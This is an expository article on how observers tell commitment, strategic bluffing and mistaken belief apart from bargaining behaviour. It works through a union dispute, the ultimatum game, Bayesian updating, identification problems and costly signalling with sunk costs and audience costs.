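# Inferring commitment from behaviour: how observers separate resolve, strategy and mistaken belief

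## What has to be told apart: commitment, strategy and mistake

Inferring commitment from behaviour means working out from an agent's actions why it will not give way. The agent may be a person, a union, a firm or a government. An observer sees it refuse an offer, repeat a threat or hold a position at a loss, but does not see the reason. Economists, game theorists and political scientists study the problem because different causes can produce the same act, and the sensible response depends on the cause.

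In an invented dispute, a bus company offers its drivers a 6 per cent rise on condition that new hires start on a lower pay scale. Other companies nearby have settled for 4 per cent. Every current driver would do better to accept the offer than to strike for a month, and outsiders think it is fair. The union refuses to accept the lower scale.

Perhaps the members think two people who drive the same bus should earn the same, and will give up money to keep it so. Or perhaps the union has bound itself. Last year its conference passed a rule forbidding the officers to sign any such scale, so they cannot sign, whatever they now think of the offer. In both cases the union is a *committed agent*, one that will hold its position even when yielding would bring it more of the material payoff at stake, because it values the position itself or has bound itself.

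The officers may also care very little about the lower scale. They may want the company to come back with 8 per cent, or want the rail company they negotiate with in the spring to notice what sort of union it will face. The union is then a *strategic agent*, meaning that it holds its position only because of what others will infer or concede, and would yield if that benefit vanished. Bluffing (feigning firmness to gain in the present bargain) and building a reputation for later bargains are both strategic in this sense.

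The union may instead have its facts wrong. It might think the company earns twice what it does, overestimate its chances in a strike, or mistake the manager's final offer for an opening one. A *mistaken agent* holds its position because of a false belief about the payoffs, the odds or the other side, and would yield if somebody corrected it.

Real refusals are often mixtures (members who do care about equal pay may still exaggerate how much), but it helps to distinguish the pure cases, which differ in what the union would do if its situation changed.

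| Why the union refuses | The audience leaves | The stakes rise, so that refusing costs more | Somebody corrects the facts | The company offers a face-saving way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It values the position | Still refuses | Refuses until the cost outruns what the position is worth to it | Still refuses | Refuses, unless it keeps the substance |
| It has bound itself | Still refuses if it cannot undo the binding; may yield if the binding was a public pledge | Refuses while breaking the bond would cost more still | Still refuses, perhaps with regret | Accepts, if the way out releases it |
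| It is bluffing or building a reputation | Yields | Yields once the cost exceeds what it hopes to gain by looking firm | Still refuses, unless it learns that nobody is impressed | Accepts, if it can do so without looking weak |
| It is mistaken | Still refuses | Refuses for as long as it expects to win | Yields | Refuses, since it sees no need of one |

Rising stakes are the least helpful of these changes. Nearly everyone gives way when the stakes are high enough, so the observer learns how much the union will bear but little about why. Removing the audience identifies the strategic union, and correcting the facts identifies the mistaken one, at least in principle.

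A public pledge counts as commitment here, although it looks like strategy. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) describes how a leader can stake the nation's honour on a demand and so incur audience costs, the penalty that citizens impose on a leader who threatens and then fails to follow through. The pledge looks like strategy because the penalty exists only if there are citizens to impose it. It counts as commitment because the leader would hold on even after learning that the rival will never concede, since the citizens would still punish a retreat.

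The other warning is that an agent that values fairness also responds to information, since it has to know what the other side is getting before it can resent the split. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found the effect described in their title in an experiment using a standard bargaining game. So a union that changes its mind when the company opens its books may have learned that the offer was fairer than it looked or, if the books show large profits, found a new reason to refuse. The change alone does not show that the union was mistaken about its own interests.

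### Press, concede or inform

How the manager should respond to the refusal depends on the reason for it. If the union is being strategic, she can wait it out, or talk where the rail company cannot hear. If the union is mistaken, waiting may lead to a needless strike that an honest set of accounts might have prevented. If the members value equal pay for its own sake, the accounts will not change their minds, and she must drop the lower pay scale or find out what it would cost to buy their consent. If a conference rule binds the officers, it may be best to help them get it repealed.

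Misreading a refusal does harm in either direction. A manager who takes every refusal for conviction will give in to bluffs, while one who takes every refusal for a bluff will eventually push someone who cannot give way. Slantchev describes a president who cannot sign a treaty that Congress dislikes, facing a ruler so used to one-man government that he does not believe it. The constraint, meant to win a better bargain, then prevents any bargain. Slantchev's worst case is leaving the last step before disaster to an opponent who has already committed and cannot back out.

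Informing an opponent can also fail, because an opponent can believe a threat and refuse anyway. In Slantchev's stylised account of the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein might not believe that Washington would fight, so Washington had to make its threat believable through public pledges and troop movements. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* instead presents Saddam as someone who expected the United States to act against him and chose to resist. Further proof of American seriousness would not have helped with such an opponent.

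*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021), written with AI bargainers in mind, gives a numerical example of one misreading. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The pot is 1, and the responder regards any share under 0.4 as unfair. Her dislike of an unfair share counts for 0.15 against accepting it, and her hope that refusing will bring better offers later adds 0.05. In a single round that both players know to be the last, she has no later offers to hope for, so she will accept anything above 0.15.

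The proposer does not know this. Her record fits two readings, the true one and another with the figures reversed, on which she mostly cares about reputation and will now accept anything above 0.05. Suppose he gives the false reading a probability of 0.9. An offer just above 0.05 leaves him about 0.95 if she accepts, so he values it at 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. An offer just above 0.15 leaves him a certain 0.85, which is 0.005 less. He therefore makes the lower offer, she refuses it, and both get nothing. If he had thought the two readings equally likely, he would have valued the lower offer at only 0.475 and made the higher one, which she would have accepted.

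### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

In game theory, an agent's *utility* is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. It reflects everything the agent cares about, including money. For the union that values equal pay, a 6 per cent rise with a lower scale for newcomers has less utility than a strike. A *belief* is the probability an agent gives to something it does not know, such as whether the company can afford 8 per cent. The mistaken union may have the same utilities as a union that would have signed and differ only in its beliefs.

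*Private information* is what one side knows and the other does not, and an agent's *type* is the set of private facts about it (its preferences, costs or fixed habits). The manager knows the offer and the refusal but not which type of union she faces, so she assigns a probability to each possible type.

An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each type of each party, such that nobody could do better by changing their own plan while the others kept to theirs. Suppose the manager always conceded after a refusal. Every strategic union would then refuse, so she would learn almost nothing from a refusal and would do better to stop conceding. Some strategic unions would then no longer find refusing worthwhile. At an equilibrium, these adjustments have stopped. In the standard version, each side can be unsure of the other's type but is right about what each type would do. This limits its use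 for studying mistaken agents, because it can represent a union that does not know the company's profits but not one that is wrong about how managers behave.

### Resolve, commitment and the commitment type

*Resolve* is the willingness to bear costs rather than give up a position, and it comes in degrees. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, a set of reviews of a book on leaders' reputations, apply nearly the same definition to states. They also describe a long debate over whether resolve is a fixed disposition, so that past conduct predicts future conduct, or depends on the issue in dispute, so that little carries over from one crisis to the next. Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*, treats resolve as an interaction between traits and stakes. Kertzer contrasts France, which fought on after nearly a third of a million casualties at Verdun,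 with the United States, which halted its operations in Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu.

Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that when one side comes to think the other more resolved, its own resolve may fall, which may in turn raise the other's. High resolve therefore does not make an agent committed, because resolve concerns how much the agent will bear and commitment concerns why. A strategic union with ten more contracts to negotiate may endure a very long strike for the sake of its reputation, and a mistaken one may endure just as long because it expects to win next week.

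A commitment is also more than a pledge, though Slantchev and others use the word for any threat or promise about future action. During the Cold War the United States promised to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland. The French, among others, doubted that it would accept nuclear war for the sake of Paris. The United States had good reason to make the threat but would have had no good reason to carry it out once an invasion had begun. Such a pledge binds nobody until something removes the temptation to break it. Slantchev's examples of what can remove it include an army blowing up the bridge behind it and a president handing the decision to a more hawkish Congress.

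The *commitment type* of game theory is narrower still. It is an imaginary agent that follows a fixed rule, such as "refuse any contract with a lower scale", without weighing anything. Modellers include a small chance of such an agent in a game to see how the other players behave when they might be facing one. The committed union of the example would give in if a strike became ruinous enough, whereas a commitment type never would. Debs and colleagues caution that the mathematics allows one type to care a great deal about one issue and hardly at all about another, although people usually take a type to be immutable. A union that won't move on pay scales may therefore be quite flexible about holiday rotas.

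The outcome of a dispute does not by itself show which side had more resolve. Maoz (1983), in *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976*, tried to explain why states that start disputes win them so often. He compared a model in which the stronger side prevails with one in which the balance of motivation and resolve decides. The second is attractive because strength explains so little. By Slantchev's estimate, the weaker side prevailed in over 40 per cent of wars. But if the only evidence that the winner had more resolve is that it won, no outcome could count against the second model, and it explains nothing. Suppose the bus company gives in on the second day of a strike. Commentators will praise the union's resolve, though the company may have yielded because it feared losing a city contract. Another union that gave up after thirty days without pay may have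 had far more resolve.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring resolve before the outcome is known, or from something other than the outcome. Kertzer did this by measuring traits that have no direct connection with war, such as patience, self-control, attitudes to risk and concern for honour, and by varying the stakes in experiments on Americans' support for military interventions. A companion analysis covered great-power interventions from 1946 to 2003. Kertzer reports that resolve still mattered when measured independently of the outcome it was supposed to explain.

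### From a refusal to a probability

Slantchev describes a common way of probing an opponent, which is to make an offer that only a fairly uncommitted one would accept. If the opponent rejects it, they are less likely to be uncommitted. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much less likely.

Leave mistakes aside for a moment, and say the manager starts with a probability of 0.3 that the union is committed and 0.7 that it is strategic. She reckons that a committed union would refuse her offer with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.6. These last two figures are the *likelihoods*, the probability of the act under each explanation. Now picture a hundred such unions. Thirty are committed, and 27 of those refuse. Seventy are strategic, and 42 of those refuse. Of the 69 refusals she would see, 27 come from committed unions:

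P(committed | refusal) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The refusal has raised her probability that the union is the committed type from 0.3 to 0.39, but the union is still more likely to be strategic than not. Game theorists would call this probability, given what the union has done so far, its *reputation*.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the act is under one explanation than under the other, here 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.39.

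Suppose again that the union may be mistaken, with starting probabilities of 0.3 for committed, 0.5 for strategic and 0.2 for mistaken. The committed and mistaken unions each refuse with probability 0.9, and the strategic union with probability 0.6. After a refusal, the probabilities are 0.36 for committed, 0.40 for strategic and 0.24 for mistaken. Both sincere explanations have become more likely, but the odds between them are still 3 to 2. The refusal gives the manager slightly more reason to think the union is sincere, but doesn't help the manager judge whether opening the books would help.

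How far Bayes' rule moves the manager's belief depends on the likelihoods she uses. If the strategic union refused with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, perhaps because refusing was costly and looking committed would gain it little, the same refusal in the two-way case would raise her probability that the union is committed from 0.3 to 0.79. She can't simply look up the 0.6, because a strategic union chooses how often to refuse partly by considering how she will interpret its refusals. The better it imitates a committed union, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1. If it imitates perfectly, her probability stays at 0.3 however many offers it turns down.

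## Checking whether the behaviour can decide the question at all

If a strategic union imitates a committed one perfectly, the manager can watch it refuse for twenty years and learn nothing about which kind it is. So before collecting more refusals, she should ask whether any number of them would settle the matter. Economists call this question *identification*. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many senses in which economists use the word, places it before estimation and testing. An answer is identified if it is the only one that would fit unlimited data of the kind being collected, so that chance plays no part. Two answers are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probabilities to everything the observer can see, and collecting more data of that kind cannot help anyone choose between them.

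Lewbel traces economists' textbook case of this problem to Philip Wright, who in 1915 discussed figures in which buyers seemed to want more pig iron as its price rose. Wright pointed out that the figures traced out a supply curve. Repeated shifts in demand had moved the market along it. Every sale depended on both buyers and sellers, so the sales alone did not show whose behaviour the curve described. A refusal likewise depends on both what the agent wants and what it expects to follow, and an observer may be unable to separate the two from the refusal alone.

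### Two reasons for turning money down

The ultimatum game, which John Harsanyi described in 1961, is useful for studying this because it is so simple. The proposer offers a split, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about the money on offer would accept any amount above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount allowed. In practice, proposers tend to offer much closer to half, and responders often reject unequal splits. In the brain-imaging study *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, responders rejected 88.1 per cent of offers of €1 out of €10, 75.8 per cent of offers of €2 and 56.7 per cent of offers of €3.

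Clifton gives the responder two motives. The first is a dislike of unfairness, which can also represent a commitment against unfair deals, and it makes her a committed agent. The second is the hope of better offers later, from this proposer or from an onlooker. That hope makes her strategic if there may really be a later round, but mistaken if she is giving up €2 to impress a stranger she will never meet again.

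Clifton's model puts both motives into one calculation. As before, the pot is 1 and any share below 0.4 counts as unfair. Let *s* be the share she is offered, *F* her dislike of accepting an unfair one and *I* what she expects to gain in future by refusing it. Faced with an unfair offer, she compares two values:

value of accepting = s − F

value of refusing = I

She accepts if s − F > I, that is, if s > F + I. If the offer is fair, neither F nor I applies, and she accepts.

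Her decision therefore depends only on the sum of F and I. The two readings in the earlier example were a proud responder, with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and a calculating responder, with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15, though each has something of both motives. At an offer of 0.10, the proud responder values accepting at −0.05 and refusing at 0.05, while the calculating responder values them at 0.05 and 0.15, so each prefers refusing by 0.10. At an offer of 0.25, each prefers accepting by 0.05. Both give the same answer to every offer because F and I add up to 0.2 for both. The likelihood ratio for every answer is therefore 1, so even a record of ten thousand games leaves the odds between the two readings unchanged.

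Other readings fit the record equally well. A responder with F = 0.2 who expects no future gain from refusing would produce the same record, and so would one who has no objection to unfairness but expects each refusal to earn her 0.2.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

If an observer's only problem is a short record, a longer one will help. Suppose the responder has refused 0.15 and accepted 0.25. The sum F + I lies between the two, and offers of 0.18 and 0.22 would narrow the range. With enough well-chosen offers, the observer could find the sum as precisely as he liked. But even if he found that it was 0.2, F could still be anything from 0 to 0.2, assuming neither F nor I is negative. In Lewbel's terms, F is *set identified*, which means that unlimited data would rule out some values, such as 0.3, but leave a range of others.

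Other explanations do predict different behaviour, but the difference is too small for anyone to detect in a lifetime. If committed unions refused 62 per cent of offers and strategic ones 60 per cent, an observer would need about 3,600 offers, on average, to turn even odds into odds of 20 to 1. Econometricians call a related problem *weak identification*. Lewbel describes it as purely a problem of finite samples, which disappears once the sample is large enough. Clifton uses "weak identifiability" in his title, but his example is the extreme case, in which the problem remains however large the sample.

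If the explanations differ slightly, a manager who bargains once a year can make progress by pooling the records of several hundred similar unions, even if collecting 3,600 offers seems hopeless. Pooling will not help if the explanations are observationally equivalent, because every record will contain the same ambiguity.

### Where the answer comes from instead

If the data cannot answer an observer's question, her answer will come from her *prior*, the probabilities she started with. Suppose the manager in the earlier three-way example sees ten refusals instead of one, and the likelihoods stay the same each time. Her probabilities become 0.59 for committed, 0.02 for strategic and 0.39 for mistaken. She has learned that the union is very unlikely to be strategic. But however many more refusals she sees, the other two probabilities will only approach 0.6 and 0.4, the same 3 to 2 odds she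 assumed before her first offer. Although her probability that the union is committed has nearly doubled from 0.3, which feels like evidence of conviction, she has no more reason than before to think it is committed rather than mistaken.

Poirier's *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998) makes the general point that anyone who starts with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) can carry out the calculation on an unidentified model, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the probabilities that come out are the ones that went in. San Martín and González (2010) quote Dennis Lindley's famous 1971 remark that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach. Lindley was right that the arithmetic never breaks down, so the manager will always get a number, but the danger is that she will mistake it for something she has found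 out.

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) divide the prior into two parts. The first concerns the quantity that data can reveal, here F + I, and the observer's initial view of it matters less as data accumulate. The second concerns how that quantity divides into F and I, and no data of this kind will revise it. Two observers who start with different views about the division can therefore keep disagreeing, however long they study the same record.

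Their disagreement matters once one of them has to make an offer. In Clifton's known last round I no longer counts, so the responder accepts any unfair offer above F. Let *p* be the probability that the proposer gives to her being the calculating responder. An offer just above 0.05 is then worth about 0.95 × p to him, against about 0.85 for one just above 0.15. The low offer looks better when

0.95 × p > 0.85, that is, when p > 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.895

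Clifton's unlucky proposer, with p = 0.9, was just past this point. Watching more games would not have helped him, because p stays the same however many games are played.

Clifton admits to biasing the result by giving the proposer a prior that favours the wrong reading. If nine in ten responders with this record really are calculating, the low offer is the better bet, and the proposer has simply met the tenth. Even then, offering low gains him an average of only 0.005 of the pot and destroys one pot in ten. If only half of such responders are calculating, it loses him an average of 0.375 of the pot, so the low offer is a bad bet for anyone who isn't sure of the nine-in-ten figure.

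Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest trying every prior that the data could not revise and reporting the range of answers. If the 0.2 may divide in any way, the probability that the responder accepts an offer of 0.10 could be anything from 0 to 1. However the 0.2 divides, she accepts an offer just above 0.2 with probability 1. A proposer who makes that offer keeps nearly 0.8, about 0.05 less than he could have kept if he had known her.

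### Models of models, and agents that hide

Unidentified models arise wherever people try to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, including when they try to learn human values this way. Clifton gives two reasons to expect this problem to be worse when the agent is interacting with other agents.

One is that the observer has more to model. To understand someone choosing between apples and pears, he needs an account of her tastes and of how she chooses. To understand the responder, he also needs an account of what she thinks proposers do after a refusal, and I already contains such a guess. She may also have views about what proposers think of her, and they may have views about those views. If there are more than two parties, each has to model the others' models of one another. The bus drivers' union may refuse because it thinks the rail company already fears it and it wants that to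 continue, or because it thinks the company despises it and it wants that to change, and the refusal looks the same in both cases.

The observer may also fail to think of the right explanation. *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half. Clifton's model cannot produce this, since its responder accepts every share above 0.4. CORE Econ suggests that these responders disliked a very unequal outcome even in their own favour, or did not want to owe a large favour that they might struggle to repay. It then calls them inequality averse. But someone worried about owing a debt in the future would refuse the same offers, so this is the same problem as with F and I, except that the offers are generous instead of mean.

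Clifton's other reason is that agents sometimes hide their motives on purpose. Someone buying apples has nothing to gain from confusing the person who studies her, but a calculating responder gains if proposers think she is proud. She therefore acts as a proud responder would, which game theorists call pooling. If proposers began to treat quick refusals as a sign of sincerity, she would start refusing quickly.

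Clifton suggests that designers of AI systems that bargain could give these systems better priors about other agents and make sure the systems can reason over the whole class of models that fit the data equally well. But designers can't use the record that created the problem to derive a better prior or detect a bad one. If the prior rests on other evidence, such as how people behave when nobody can trace their answers, then that evidence distinguishes between the models, and designers should look for more of it.

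A proposer who reasons over every model that fits won't overlook one, but can still do badly. The proposer in the example considered both readings, averaged them correctly and still got nothing. He would have done better if he had considered more values of F and thought every one from 0 to 0.2 equally likely. By his estimate, an offer of s up to 0.2 would then have succeeded with probability s / 0.2. His expected takings, (1 − s) × s / 0.2, rise all the way to s = 0.2, so he would have offered about that much and she would have accepted. But treating the values as equally likely is also a prior, and this one happened to be cautious. Clifton notes that with a large class of models, a realistic agent may not be able to do the averaging at all.

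### How far the tie reaches

Clifton's result applies to data from games in which *I* never changes. If the record had included a few games that the responder knew to be her last, *I* would have been zero in those games, and her response to a single offer of 0.10 would have shown whether she was proud or calculating.

Laboratory ultimatum games are meant to make I zero by having strangers play anonymously, and often only once. If they succeed, refusals in the laboratory measure F alone. But I is the responder's expectation, and the experimenter controls only the rules. The responder may doubt that the game is anonymous, or bring to it expectations she formed among neighbours she meets every day. Castillo, Cross and Freer, who study choices in simple bargaining games, cite Charles Manski's demonstration that decision rules cannot be identified separately from beliefs. An experimenter therefore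 cannot infer the responder's values from her answer without knowing what she believes about later rounds.

Changing the situation does not always help either. *Fairness overrides reputation* gave responders an 8/2 split and told them what else the proposer could have offered. They rejected the split most often when the alternative was 5/5. This is evidence against a fixed line at 0.4 between fair and unfair offers. It does not separate F from I, because a responder who wanted a reputation for punishing meanness would also punish it most when an equal split was available. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* has a similar limitation. It found that people refused unequal offers more often in the ultimatum game than in a comparison game that gave them less power to punish. Having less power makes refusal less useful for teaching proposers a lesson, but also less satisfying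 to someone who simply wants a mean proposer to suffer. A change in the situation can separate F from I only if it affects one and not the other.

Real behaviour is less tidy than the model, but that need not help an observer tell the proud responder from the calculating one. In the model, a responder whose F and I add up to 0.2 always refuses €1 out of €10 and always accepts €3. The brain-imaging study found no such sharp cutoff. Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance rises smoothly as s exceeds F + I by more. That chance still depends only on the sum, so the two responders accept every offer equally often. If I grew as offers got meaner and F did not, the rate at which refusals fell as offers improved might separate the two, but only for an observer who already knew how I grew. As Lewbel says, identification always requires a model, even in an experiment.

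### Writing the predictions down

A reader can check for this problem in any dispute. Before gathering more evidence, write down what each explanation predicts in every situation you might observe, and look for one in which the predictions differ. For Clifton's responders the list looks like this:

| Offer | Proud responder, ordinary round | Calculating responder, ordinary round | Proud responder, known last round | Calculating responder, known last round |
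|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.10 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 0.18 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.30 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The two responders behave identically in ordinary rounds, but in a known last round they respond differently to one of the four offers. A proposer who always made the safe offer of 0.18 in last rounds could play for years without discovering which responder he faced.

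The observer should write down definite predictions before looking at the behaviour. Halevy and Peters, in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, point out that rival theories of why people care about each other's payoffs can all fit the results of various experiments if the theorist chooses suitable preferences and beliefs. They therefore make small changes to the ultimatum game, such as setting a minimum offer, and compare how each theory predicts behaviour will change. The manager has a similar problem if "the union is strategic" can mean that it wants to impress whoever is watching, because there is always an audience and the claim can then be made to fit many kinds of behaviour.

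Most of what she knows about the union comes from public meetings that the rail company follows closely. A committed, strategic or mistaken union would refuse at those meetings, so ten more of them would not help her tell which kind this one is. But perhaps the union once faced a similar claim at a small depot that nobody reported on, where a strategic union would have settled but a committed one would not. Or perhaps an earlier dispute continued after both sides had seen the audited accounts, when a mistaken union should have softened its position. One case like that could be more useful to her than the whole public record. If she can't find one, she is relying on her prior and on her estimate of how harmful each error would be, and she should tell the board so before it decides to sit out a strike.

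## Weighing a single costly act

The union stops work for a day before the next round of talks. Each driver loses a day's pay and won't get it back, whatever the company does afterwards. How much should this raise the manager's probability that the union is committed?

She can work it out in four steps. She lists the types of union she might be facing, considers what a strike would cost each type and what it might gain, uses this to predict which types would strike and how often, and then applies Bayes' rule. The middle steps matter because a union that lacked conviction would also give up a day's pay if it expected her to treat the lost pay as proof of conviction.

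### Signals, indices and the price of a degree

After 1945 the United States promised to fight for countries all over the world and needed others to believe it. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1950s that a state could solve this problem by tying its hands, making it impossible or extremely damaging to go back on its word. It could sign a binding treaty, station a small force abroad, or even give a computer the ability to start a war.

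Schelling mainly studied how an actor can make itself believed, while Robert Jervis, in a 1970 book, looked more closely at what the other side should believe. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, explains that Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from *indices*, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor to fake. A union's statement that its members are furious is a signal, and the size of the strike fund in its audited accounts is an index. But an index is only evidence that people *believe* is hard to fake. If the union learns that the manager reads its accounts, it can borrow money the week before the audit to make the fund look larger.

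Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, took the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis but defined them differently. Spence's signals are characteristics a job applicant can change, usually at some cost, such as education, and his indices are those the applicant cannot change, such as age. A costly act is therefore a signal for Spence, while Jervis kept that word for low-cost acts. The wide sense is more useful here, so *signal* will mean any act or statement from which an observer may learn the agent's type, whatever it costs.

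In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and the rest produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not raise their output, but *y* units of it cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker only *y*/2. Suppose the employer guesses that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education produces 2 and everybody else produces 1, and pays them those amounts. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 she would get without it, so she gets the education. The employer's guess is right every time, so he has no reason to change it.

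Any threshold between 1 and 2 would have worked just as well. Below 1, everyone would get the education, and above 2, nobody would. The employer can therefore be perfectly informed even when workers get more education than is needed to tell them apart. If education did not exist, he would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and even the productive workers would be better off than with their degrees.

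Game theorists call this outcome *separating*, because different types act differently and the act reveals the type. If education had cost both groups the same, they would all have made the same choice and the act would have revealed nothing, which is called *pooling*. In a *partly revealing* outcome, one type always sends the signal and another sends it some of the time, so the observer learns something but is not sure.

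### What a one-day strike reveals

The union's strike turns out to be partly revealing if the numbers are right. Let the prize, getting rid of the lower pay scale, be worth 1 to either type of union. The manager's starting probabilities are 0.3 for a committed union and 0.7 for a strategic one. The one-day strike costs the union 0.25 whatever follows. After it, the company either drops the scale or holds firm, and if the company holds firm the union either gives way or begins an all-out strike. The payoffs, before subtracting the cost of any one-day strike, are these:

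| Outcome | Committed union | Strategic union | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company drops the scale | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The company holds firm and the union gives way | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The company holds firm and the union strikes all-out | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2/3 |

An all-out strike is equally painful for both unions. They differ only in how they feel about giving way, which would make the committed union lose something it values for its own sake. Therefore, if the company holds firm, only the committed union will strike.

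The company should hold firm if the union is likely enough to give way. If the company assigns probability *p* to the union being committed, holding firm is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 2/3 to the company on average, and dropping the scale is worth 0. These are equal when p = 0.6, so the company holds firm below that and concedes above it.

In the only stable outcome where unions use one-day strikes, some strategic unions bluff by striking too, just enough of them to leave the company undecided about conceding. If only committed unions struck, the company would concede to every union that did, and a strategic union could gain 0.75 by copying them. If all unions struck, the company would learn nothing from the strike. It would still put the probability that a union is committed at 0.3, so it would hold firm, and each strategic union would lose 0.25.

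If strategic unions bluff with probability *b*, the company's probability that the union is committed after a one-day strike is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b), which equals 0.6 when b = 2/7. A strategic union is willing either to bluff or to stay at work only if bluffing is also worth exactly 0. That happens if the company concedes with probability 0.25 and holds firm with probability 0.75, since 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 = 0. A committed union strictly prefers to stage the one-day strike, which gives it an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.5) − 0.25 = −0.375. Without that strike, the company would take the union for a strategic one and hold firm, and the union would go on all-out strike and get −0.5.

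Out of a hundred unions, then, all 30 committed ones and 20 of the 70 strategic ones strike for a day. No union has to choose at random, because 2/7 can be the share of strategic unions that take the risk. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 2/7, or 3.5, which is decent evidence of commitment but far from proof. The signal also reduces the number of all-out strikes from 30 to 22.5.

Doubling the cost of the one-day strike to 0.5 would not make it better evidence of commitment. The company would concede half the time instead of a quarter, so bluffing would still be worth 0, and strategic unions would still bluff just often enough to leave the company indifferent about conceding. The strike starts to separate the two types only when it costs more than 1, the most a strategic union can gain by winning. A committed union would accept a cost of up to 1.5, because winning also saves it from an all-out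 strike. Unlike in Spence's example, the signal costs both types the same here, and the types differ in how much they gain by winning.

The starting probabilities matter too. If the manager had started at 0.7 instead of 0.3, every union could strike for a day and the company would concede to all of them, as long as it assumed that any union that stayed at work was weak. The manager would learn nothing from a strike, because every union would call one.

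### Spending money and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a threat believable. A leader can *sink costs*, taking a loss at once that he can't recover whatever happens, or *tie hands*, so that he takes a loss only if he fails to carry out the threat. The main example of tying hands is making a public pledge, which creates audience costs.

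The one-day strike is a sunk cost. To tie its hands instead, the union could have its general secretary promise on television never to accept the lower scale. If breaking that promise would lower the union's payoff by 0.25, strategic unions still bluff with probability 2/7, but a bluffer now loses nothing when the company believes it. To keep bluffing from being profitable, the company has to hold firm more often, with probability 0.8 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). A committed union never breaks its promise, so it avoids the penalty and its average payoff is −0.2 instead of −0.375. All-out strikes rise from 22.5 to 24 in a hundred. Fearon finds the same pattern in his model, where leaders do better on average by tying their hands even though this creates a greater risk of war.

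Fearon also finds that leaders, who can choose the size of their signal, never bluff with either kind. The unions bluff because the size of their signal is fixed. If a committed union could choose, it would stage a longer strike costing just over 1. No strategic union would copy it, so the company would concede, and the committed union would end up just below 0, which is better than −0.375.

If the promise is larger, so that the union would lose more than 0.5 by breaking it, even a strategic union would rather strike all-out than back down. The company can then be sure that the union will strike, but it still doesn't know what sort of union made the promise, because the promise commits even a strategic union to striking. An observer can learn from a sunk cost something about what the agent was already like, and the cost does not change what the agent will do next. A tied hand, such as this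 promise, can change what the agent will do, so it can be excellent evidence of the agent's next action but poor evidence of the motive.

Tying hands is dangerous because it can commit both sides to war. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), audience costs grow for as long as a public confrontation continues. If both leaders hold out long enough, each may come to prefer war to retreat. Each then knows for certain that the other won't back down, but this knowledge no longer helps them avoid war.

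All of this assumes that leaders can raise audience costs when they want to, which is doubtful. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, reports that a 2007 test by Michael Tomz found evidence that the penalty for backing down is larger after fighting has begun, but no evidence that a president can adjust it beforehand, when he would need it as a signal. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes continuing disputes about whether audience costs exist and how anyone would know. They are hard to observe because leaders who fear the penalty try to avoid it. It is also unclear which leaders face them. Many scholars thought that democracies had the advantage, but *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that domestic groups can hold other leaders to account as well.

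Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the agent incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later, so two more combinations are possible. *Instalment costs* fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. *Reducible costs* are incurred now, but the agent can recover them by carrying out the threat. For example, a union that buys a month's groceries for its strikers has wasted the money unless it strikes. Most real signals are mixtures. Building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, and running it is an instalment cost. Quek estimates the running costs of an American base in Europe at roughly 260 million dollars a year.

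### When the signal is an army

Mobilising troops is the standard example of a sunk cost, but soldiers are also useful in a war. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev argues that mobilisation therefore costs money whatever happens and also makes war more attractive compared with backing down. He finds that this combination makes bluffing possible again. If a signal only tied leaders' hands, with no upfront cost, the most determined could stake as much as they liked, because they would never expect to lose the stake, and bluffers could not match them. But troops cost money even when the threat succeeds. This limits how many a determined state will mobilise, and a less determined one may be able to afford the same number.

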